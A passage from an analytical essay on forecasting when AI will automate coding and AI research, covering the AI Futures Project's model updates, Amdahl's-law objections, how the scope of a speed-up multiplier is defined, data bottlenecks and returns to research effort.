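| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x today instead of 2x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x today instead of 2x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, while Anthropic's staff survey gives 4x. The choice of threshold matters little, which is an advantage over the time horizon method. The doubling time matters more, because the wait to reach the threshold is proportional to it. Anthropic's surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the extra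 productivity by the same factor, their answers still give the right doubling time, although they overstate today's uplift.

This simple method leaves out the feedback from faster research, which the full model includes, according to the AI Futures Project's account of the update. The full model uses today's uplift and doubling time to calculate how capable an AI must be to automate all coding. It then simulates how quickly effective compute reaches the level needed, with AI research work speeding up progress. The doubling time also shrinks as AI gets closer to being able to do every coding task.

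The forecasters combined this with two other methods, one based on time horizon and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased towards their existing views.

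Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjustments by hand, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Lifland's date is later than his model's output partly because he allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He made the same allowance for the *AI 2027* version and thinks he was right to.

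### The November 2026 update

The forecasts changed again within three months, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7x speed-up to AI, which they calculate by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x figure to a baseline of 1.

The earlier formulas can also be used to calculate the software multiplier from the overall speed-up. An overall speed-up of 1.7x requires a software multiplier of 2.4 if compute supplies half of normal progress, or about 2 if it supplies a third. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up puts reality 5 months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The model's estimates of early speed-ups, which they had made more conservative in December 2025, now seem to have been too conservative.

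They responded by forecasting the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
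| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the one to be most cautious about. Filtering discards at least 96% of the simulations and keeps only those in which AI speeds up research unusually early, so the result depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3x, AI's contribution would be only 1.24x, and the filter would keep a very different set of simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

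The straight-line method assumes that the recent pace is real and will last, but not that progress will accelerate further, and it doesn't depend on what caused the recent acceleration. Infobae reported that METR had doubts about the pace. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the index could lead to an underestimate if automating more research tasks sped up progress further.

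The group jointly forecasts the superhuman AI researcher for 2027, about three years earlier than Lifland's previous median. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can also replace its programmers, so his and Halstead's August medians for the Automated Coder are out of date. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting, since small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. He also argues that much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting a faster pace.

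### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If a fraction p of a job goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)*

If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), even if s is infinite. A 5x speed-up is impossible if more than 20% of the work stays at its old speed. That limit falls to 4% for a 25x speed-up, 0.4% for 250x and 0.05% for 2,000x.

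*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI research involves far too many kinds of work for a 2,000x speed-up, which it calls "pricing to perfection". Researchers run experiments, clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and check models for safety. Different subjects may also need their own experts and their own ways of generating data and judging answers. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest and will slow down the whole process.

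Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time, an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't help run them could make research go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would teach researchers more. According to the critique, not every bottleneck has such a way around it, and AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to run them.

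Both arguments have some merit, and the disagreement also affects formulas for much smaller speed-ups. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.8x. METR's formula for researcher uplift gives 2.8x for eight times as much code. This higher figure depends on researchers putting the extra code to good use, perhaps by choosing projects that need more of it. METR also describes a more general formula in which code and other work can be needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In that case, extra code alone is worth very little.

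Ryan Greenblatt answered the critique in the comments with an example from pure mathematics, which hardly needs compute. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. He thought the critique's wording would wrongly rule out this speed-up too, and that a good objection would have to be about compute. He added that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and on that reading no slow human work would be left.

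The critic accepted that the argument had mostly depended on misunderstanding the milestones, and considered applying the objection to the human-only times instead. The objection seems to belong there. If the superhuman researcher has to be good at evaluating data, managing training runs and hundreds of other things, Amdahl's law no longer limits it much once it exists, but people might need far more than 4 years to build it, starting from a superhuman coder.

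One *AI 2027* author replied that the forecast already accounted for bottlenecks. Another explained that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research. Data collection seemed separate to the second author, who was unsure whether the multiplier should exclude AI-made data and was open to changing that.

The replies don't address the possibility that some experiments have a minimum length, such as a training run that must finish before anyone can learn from it. If so, beyond some speed researchers will gain nothing by working faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for compute by assuming that researchers with a thirtieth of the compute progress at 22% of the rate, but this figure comes from a poll about a tenfold cut, and nobody has tested it at the extremes. A multiplier of 5 might still be possible with such a limit, but 2,000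 would mean fitting more than five years of software progress into each day.

The critique suggested watching how many kinds of research work AI speeds up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. Between March and October 2026, though, the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion.

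The AI Futures Project has since added some delays of this kind to its forecasts. Its August model simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm helps only once a model has been trained with it. This change makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allows for steps that the model leaves out. In a quarter of his simulations, AI takes at least six months to go from automating coding to matching top experts at nearly everything, however high the multiplier goes.

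## When the choice of scope changes the date

A forecaster can move AI-made training data from the baseline to the speed-up without changing the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would need 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. With the multiplier fixed at 5, the step takes 0.8 years. Their baseline lets people use AI-made data. If another forecaster excluded that data, and people without it worked at a third of the pace (an invented figure), the baseline would be 12 years. But the real company would still use all its AI, so the multiplier would rise to 15 and the step would still take 0.8 years.

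If the ban makes the baseline k times slower, then:

*wait = (k × human-only years) / (k × multiplier) = human-only years / multiplier*

The k cancels because the ban changes only the imaginary company. The real company still does the same research with the same data and finishes on the same day.

### Mixing definitions

The date goes wrong when the two numbers come from different definitions.

| | Multiplier of 5 (data in the baseline) | Multiplier of 15 (data in the speed-up) |
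|---|---|---|
| 4 human-only years (AI-made data allowed) | 0.8 years | 0.27 years |
| 12 human-only years (AI-made data banned) | 2.4 years | 0.8 years |

The two mixed answers are about three months and almost two and a half years, a ninefold difference. In practice, this error probably matters more than the choice of scope.

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode *50*, 2026), Lifland said forecasters can divide human-only years by the multiplier because they are "comparing like to like", with people and AI starting at the same stage and the same easy ideas still to find. He imagined an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold, but would make very little progress if software were already almost as efficient as it could ever be. So a multiplier applies only to human-only years from the same stage and, for the same reason, with the same list of permitted uses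 of AI.

Forecasters can break this rule without noticing, because the multiplier and the human-only years usually come from different sources. Kokotajlo and Lifland took their larger multipliers mostly from surveys of researchers, and their human-only years from their own judgement. For the case where the superhuman researcher needs a scientific advance, they guessed 2 to 15 years, partly by looking at the decade of progress from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns video games from little data. Because AlphaGo learned partly from games against itself, a guess based on that decade already includes AI-made data, and dividing it by a multiplier measured against a company without such data would be a mistake.

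Their treatment of training environments may contain a small error in the other direction. They give a 25% chance to the scenario where the coder lacks only the right environments. There, they divide about 2 human-only years by a multiplier of 5 to get a wait of 0.4 years. But that multiplier doesn't account for building environments faster. If a superhuman coder could do most of that work in weeks, 0.4 years is too long.

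Some critics say that collecting data from people will limit the multiplier, because AI can't make people produce data much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that synthetic data will probably ease this bottleneck. Under their definition, both companies have synthetic data, so the reply fits only if the human-only years are also based on the assumption that people no longer have to wait for human data.

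The scope of a measured speed-up also depends on how it was measured. A multiplier based on rising benchmark scores will include gains from AI-generated data, even if the forecaster meant to exclude them, while one based on a survey of engineers' productivity probably won't.

### When data changes pace

Scope matters when the contribution of AI-made data changes over time and the forecaster's baseline assumes that it won't. Suppose the superhuman coder writes such good training data that people using it could finish the step in 3 years instead of 4. For a forecaster who includes AI-made data in the baseline and uses a multiplier of 5, the wait falls from 0.8 years to 0.6. A forecaster who excludes it would keep a baseline of 12 years but raise the multiplier from 15 to 20, and would also get 0.6. Both would be right if they noticed the improvement, but the first could more easily miss it,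 because it changes the human-only years, where forecasters usually assume that the future will resemble the past.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. It assumes that:

- the company has 4 years of software progress to go, at the ordinary pace;
- half of that progress would come from better data and half from better algorithms;
- AI research work doubles the pace of the algorithms half, and this multiplier stays at 2 throughout;
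- training compute and experiment compute play no separate part.

All of these numbers are invented, including the equal shares.

A forecaster who applies the multiplier of 2 to everything divides 4 years by 2 and gets 2.0 years. This is right if AI speeds up work on data as much as work on algorithms.

If the algorithms half of progress doubles in speed and the data half continues at its ordinary pace, the company makes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 years of progress each year, so it needs 2.7 years to make four years of progress. Of those four years, 2.7 come from algorithms and only 1.3 from data. The result depends on the assumption that extra progress on algorithms can make up for the shortfall in data.

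Data might instead be a strict bottleneck, meaning that nothing can replace the full two years' worth of better data. If the company does the data work and the algorithm work one after the other, the data takes 2 years and the algorithms take 1, for a total of 3 years. If the data work has to run alongside the algorithm work and normally takes the whole 4 years, for example because the company has to wait for slow real-world trials, the total stays at 4 years however good the AI researchers are.

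Finally, better models might triple the pace of the data half by writing better problems and solutions. The company then makes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 years of progress each year and finishes in 1.6 years.

The first, second and fourth cases all follow from one formula, in which d is data's share of ordinary progress, m is the multiplier for algorithms, and q is how many times faster data improves than before:

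*wait = ordinary years / ((1 − d) × m + d × q)*

For the sequential bottleneck, the times add instead:

*wait = ordinary years × ((1 − d) / m + d / q)*

With half of progress coming from data, larger multipliers give these waits in years:

| Case | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything speeds up | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Data stays at its ordinary pace | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
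| Data stays at its ordinary pace and is a strict bottleneck, in sequence | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Data improves three times as fast | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

Compared with a forecast in which everything speeds up by the same multiplier, the date comes earlier if data speeds up by more than that multiplier and later if it speeds up by less. If the pace of data triples, for example, the date moves earlier when the multiplier is 2 and later when it is 5. A forecast that assumed all software progress would go 25 times as fast could therefore be too early even if AI-made data is very good.

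At a multiplier of 25, the difference between 0.16 and 0.31 years is less than two months, which is too small to matter for most purposes when other inputs are so uncertain. The strict bottleneck adds almost two years, and a higher multiplier can't remove that delay.

The result also depends on how much of the progress comes from data. At a multiplier of 2, the four cases range from 1.9 to 2.2 years if data supplies a tenth of progress, and from 1.4 to 3.8 years if it supplies nine tenths.

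The fourth case also shows that the multiplier can mislead when read by itself. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's static-role rule, people in the human-only baseline may also use the better AI-made data, so the baseline would go twice as fast as before (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2) and take 2 years. The real company goes 2.5 times as fast as before, so its progress multiplier is only 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, compared with 1.5 in the second case, where data didn't speed up. Better data has lowered the multiplier while shortening the wait from 2.7 years to 1.6, so a reader who followed only the multiplier would wrongly think that the date had moved later.

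### How strict the bottleneck could be

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that forecasts of rapid self-improvement, including Forethought's own, overestimate the speed of progress if data becomes harder to improve. These forecasts extend the past rate of "algorithmic progress", much of which may have come from better data.

There are two reasons to expect this. First, developers have improved their data largely by collecting what people already know, for instance by paying experts to record demonstrations or by turning existing software into training environments. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct superior examples itself, which takes more thought and more compute. Second, new techniques arrive without the millions of posts, tutorials and programs from which models learned the old ones. A model with expert knowledge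 of the Transformer might have only a shallow understanding of its replacement until people or AIs have produced similar material about it.

Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes, and it expects progress to keep accelerating despite them. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and another month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the two steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months, a total delay of 2.5 months.

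Forethought's limit of two roughly matches the second case. If data supplies half of progress and doesn't speed up, the company takes 1.3 times as long as the simple forecast at a multiplier of 2 and 1.9 times as long at a multiplier of 25, but never twice as long. In general, the factor can't exceed 1 / (1 − d), where d is the share of progress that data supplies. If that share were nine tenths, the factor could approach 10. So Forethought's limit holds only if data supplies no more than about half of progress or AI speeds up work on data as well. AI seems likely to speed up that work at least partly, since developers already use it to write and check training tasks. Forethought also points out that in many fields data has been getting close to the level of top experts for some time. If software progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small.

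*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* defends the strict bottleneck. It argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. On this view, learning from fewer examples wouldn't help where no relevant examples exist. Simulations and synthetic data wouldn't help either, partly because AI researchers couldn't tell success from failure at tasks they don't yet understand.

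Forethought answers that the AI researchers could replace today's way of learning with one that needs as few examples as a person does. Such methods tend to work far outside the field they were developed in. For example, the method that trained a network to master chess can also train one to master Go, even though the chess network itself is bad at Go. AI could also get the missing examples quickly if people cooperated. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Many companies would refuse, since their data helps keep them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects competition to weaken this resistance, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

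This last estimate seems optimistic, because it depends on employers, employees and regulators all moving quickly. But the disagreement is mostly about jobs outside AI laboratories. A laboratory has complete access to its own research, so it can see where its models fail and build tasks and tests to fix the failures. A strict data bottleneck is therefore much more likely to delay AI that can do all white-collar work than to delay the superhuman AI researcher. However, Forethought thinks a shortage of data on skills like research taste could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, depending on how well training on some tasks improves performance on others.

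### Trends that already include AI-made data

Many forecasts extend a trend in AI capability instead of estimating human-only years. Such a trend already includes any past gains from AI-made data. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that his group plots coding ability against effective compute, which includes gains from more efficient data and algorithms.

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, including 5 points from AI-generated data, and a milestone is 30 points away. If the trend continues, the index will reach the milestone in 2 years. A forecaster who reads that AI-generated data contributes 5 points a year might add them to the trend and get 20 points a year and a wait of 1.5 years, but this would count those 5 points twice because the trend already includes them.

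But now suppose that models have become better at writing training data, and its contribution really is rising from 5 points a year to 10. Progress will then be 20 points a year, and 1.5 years is right. If the 5 points came from a one-time improvement, such as switching from raw web pages to rewritten ones, progress will fall to 10 points a year and the wait will be 3 years. A forecaster should therefore add only the change:

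*future progress = past trend + (future gain from AI-made data − past gain from it)*

Neither number in the brackets is known for the leading models, so most forecasters leave out the whole term. In effect, they assume that the contribution of AI-made data will stay the same.

The recent trend may include a temporary boost of this kind. In the AI Futures Project's account of its December 2025 model, Kokotajlo noted that capability had been rising faster since 2024. One plausible explanation was that companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning. They could increase it very quickly while it used little of their compute, but not once it made up most of a training run, so he expected growth to slow towards its long-run average. By the autumn of 2026, METR's assessment showed no such slowdown at Anthropic. Either the boost was lasting longer than he expected or something else, such as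 research done by AI, had replaced it.

A forecast can also count AI's contribution to research twice. The AI Futures Project's model used to treat the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. This caused little error while AI hardly helped. As AI began to help more, the model underestimated past growth in effective compute, and so overestimated how much capability each increase would bring. It then included AI's help when simulating future growth, and predicted the Automated Coder too early. The forecasters corrected this in August 2026. The same error could occur with AI-made data if someone added it to a model as a separate accelerator without first removing its past contribution from the trend.

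### How forecasters adjust for data

The AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which matches the first case in the simple model above, where everything speeds up together. This assumption has some support, since much of the work of improving data is research and engineering that AI could take over. But it doesn't allow for progress in data to fall behind progress in algorithms or get ahead of it.

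Lifland corrects for this by hand. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding when run with his inputs. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks, but didn't say how much of the year and a half came from each. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He thought data could be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes, but judged a small delay more likely. One concern was that tasks lasting weeks or months are hard to create, which could slow growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

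He kept the data adjustment in August 2026. It seems to be a judgement about the second case, and he has not published a corresponding one for the fourth, in which better models make much better data. This is reasonable as a single best guess, but a forecaster who expects AI-written training environments to improve dramatically soon should probably not copy the adjustment.

### Hardware and the wider economy

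The AI Futures Project's model uses a fixed projection of growth in computing power, so AI can't increase that growth by improving chips or expanding the economy. Lifland and Halstead both expect that including these effects would shorten takeoff (here, the time between the automation of coding and much more capable AI).

In December, Lifland raised his chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, but his chance of doing so in under a year only from 26% to 30%. He made these changes mainly to account for hardware and economic automation, which he reasoned take longer to have an effect than software research does, though a year might be enough. They matter most in simulations where software alone fails to produce a rapid takeoff. A second, smaller reason was that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

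Halstead's method in August was more mechanical. For each simulation, he drew a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each with equal probability, and shortened any takeoff that exceeded it. This halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years and quarters its probability of one longer than ten. The limits don't affect the fastest takeoffs, which he instead lengthened to allow for steps that the model leaves out.

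Hardware improvements take longer than software improvements to raise effective compute, because better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only with chips that haven't been made yet. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, builds this difference into its equations. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, loses 30% of its stock each year as chips wear out or become obsolete (roughly the rate in *GATE*), and spends enough each year to buy 50 more units. If its software becomes twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles at once. If new chips become twice as efficient, the same spending buys 100 units, so after a year the company has 170 units instead of 120, a gain of 1.4x. After three years the gain is only 1.8x.

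Making more chips also requires more factories. *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for these factories, and assumes that the cost of expanding computing power rises faster than the square of the speed of expansion. AI could speed up some of this work, but a takeoff that lasted only a few months would end before most of the new chips arrived.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, includes more of these routes. It simulates software research, hardware research and rising spending on training runs. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. In his median results, hardware progress speeds up almost as much as software progress. Ten years before full automation, the computing power a dollar buys takes 3.1 years to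 double, and one year before, it takes 0.3 years.

*GATE* builds on Davidson's approach and adds a fuller model of the economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Money drives research in *GATE*, and the model doesn't track whether people or AI do the work, so better software can't directly supply more research labour, unlike in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this gives *GATE* a slower takeoff that starts slightly earlier. They also object that its default settings allow software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

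| | AI Futures Project's model | Davidson's 2023 model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour speeds up software research | Yes | Yes | Only through investment |
| Hardware research responds to AI progress | No | Yes | Yes, through investment |
| Spending on compute | Projected in advance | Rises within the model | Chosen within the model |
| Data as a separate input | No | No | No |
| Median forecast | 2032 for the superhuman coder (December 2025) | 2040 for AGI when published | 2034 for AGI |

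AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, so the dates are for different milestones. They are also weak evidence about the effect of scope. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's model with newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update shifts the median by around a decade without changing what the model covers.

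The choice between these models reflects a disagreement about whether research is the main way AI will matter. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose argument Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, think most of AI's value will come from its use throughout the economy. They cite estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in workers' productivity, and they expect that automating AI research would require such broad abilities that it might come after the automation of most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from outside research, but they still expect companies to automate AI research early because the companies have strong incentives and easy access to the data, and the work happens entirely on computers. The 20% figure is weak evidence about dates because it concerns what made ordinary workers more productive, not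 how quickly a laboratory can improve its next model. The rapid automation of coding since then also supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view.

The wider models account for AI-made data no better than the narrow one. Davidson's model counts every improvement in algorithms as extra effective compute, and *GATE* leaves out the supply, cost and quality of data. *GATE* warns that this could make its dates for automation too early if data runs short while compute is plentiful, especially for work that requires physical experiments. It suggests adding data as a complement to compute, so that more of one could not fully make up for a lack of the other.

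## Whether AI-made data could sustain an acceleration

Forecasts that AI will compress years of progress into months depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. This loop doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. A growing workforce of AI researchers might only maintain the old pace, or fall short of it.

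### The returns to research effort

Researchers study this contest with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If r is 2, the work grows by a factor of 1.4, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so progress stays steady. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows.

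This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. They usually get less done, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computing power. If p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles, then:

*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))*

So r determines whether progress accelerates, while p affects how quickly.

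### How researchers estimate r

The usual method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers in three fields: language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

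Papers are a poor measure of effort. The Transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers would miss. So Ho and Whitfill also tried OpenAI's own staff and computing power since late 2022:

*r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96*

The 1.1 is the growth rate of software efficiency, on a scale where 1.1 means roughly tripling each year. The 1.3 and 0.85 are the growth rates of compute spending and staff, weighted by their estimated shares of the research budget.

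Even an r of 0.96 is too high an estimate for a software-only explosion, in which AI multiplies labour but the number of chips stays the same. The budget shares suggest that compute supplies two thirds of the research input and labour only one third. Ho and Whitfill conclude that, if so, every estimate of r should be divided by three, which would lower even an estimate of 1.9 to about 0.6.

This correction assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two models. Labour can readily replace compute in the first model, but extra labour achieves little without extra compute in the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models.

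Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden took a third approach in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | 4 |
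| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are rough judgements, and two of them change the estimate by nearly a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, and their range runs from a third of that to three times as much, or 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after AI automates research, and about the same chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in one year. Much of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial boost from automation, which they put at 8x for software, rather than from later acceleration. With their median values for r and p (1.2 and 0.3), each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before.

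Chan and colleagues get a much faster acceleration from the paper-based estimates. With an r of about 1.4, they calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months if no other bottleneck appeared. But they also use a p of 1.4, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say the data can't determine p's value. With the same r and a p of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years.

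All these figures also depend on how fast software has been improving. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that estimates of r usually assume software improves 3x a year, while his best guess is now 10x. Using 10x in the calculation from OpenAI's inputs would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0. Dividing by three to account for fixed compute would still leave r below 1.

### Gains that did not come from research

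These methods credit nearly all software progress to research effort. If some of the progress had another cause, r is too high:

*corrected r = measured r × (1 − share of progress from other causes)*

The value of r falls from 1.2 to 1 if about 17% of past progress had another cause, and from 1.9 to 1 if 47% did.

Growth in training compute is one such cause. Since the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, some apparent progress in ideas came from running a few old ideas on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

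*capability = (the smaller of efficiency and compute) × compute*

With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing further. A huge workforce of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would quickly reach this limit. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. If so, they might find other kinds of algorithms once compute stopped growing.

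Some errors instead understate the feedback. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out post-training, and that a single brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. If AI researchers improve in ability as well as number, the feedback will be stronger than a count of researchers implies.

Whether gains from data belong in r depends on where the data came from. Designing a better data filter is research that AI could do more of, so gains from better filters belong in r. But people had already written the text on the internet, and companies paid experts to write answers. More AI researchers can't produce more of either, so crediting these gains to research makes the feedback look stronger than it is.

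AI-made data from a fixed recipe shouldn't count towards r either, because a better model can write better data without anyone doing more research. In this case, though, there is real feedback, because the better data will improve the next model, which will then write better data again. A forecast that excludes this gain from r needs to count it elsewhere, or it will understate how much AI helps to improve AI.

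### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues' framework, which uses elasticities, can distinguish these routes. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For example, if 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, and the strengths of separate loops add. Their simplest model of AI has two loops. In the first, existing software efficiency makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, efficiency raises capability, and capability speeds up the search for improvements. Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.3. In the second, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%, so its strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the two loops have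 a combined strength of 0.7.

With a total of 0.7, a 1% gain in software efficiency speeds up new improvements by only 0.7%, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls as the software improves. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises, even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. For this to happen in the example, AI would have to become useful enough to research to raise the 0.5 to about 0.9.

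### How close AI is to the threshold

To compare the second loop with real figures, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

*returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1*

They set the first factor to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third to 6.5, based on how much scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

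The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not found a clear benefit from AI for engineers. If staff have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, productivity has grown by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, per point. The loop would then be about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

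Other reasonable inputs change the answer:

- The 4x figure covers only labour and is probably too high. Under Redwood Research's rule, a fourfold labour speed-up makes software research only 2.15 times as productive, which is about 5% per point.
- If software efficiency improves 10x a year instead of 3x, the first factor roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough.
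- Research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The gain per point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect this because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the newer model scored fewer than 8 points higher, going from 4x to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported by the autumn would mean a gain of more than 15% per point, though the 12x figure is weak evidence. The calibration is useful mostly for identifying what to measure, and it can't establish which side of the threshold AI is on.

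### A loop through data

Data appears in two of Cunningham and colleagues' models. In their model of bottlenecks, data helps produce capability, but nothing in the model produces data, so it can only hold progress back. In a fuller model, capability raises economic output, which can mean GDP or one company's revenue. The output pays for more data, which raises capability.

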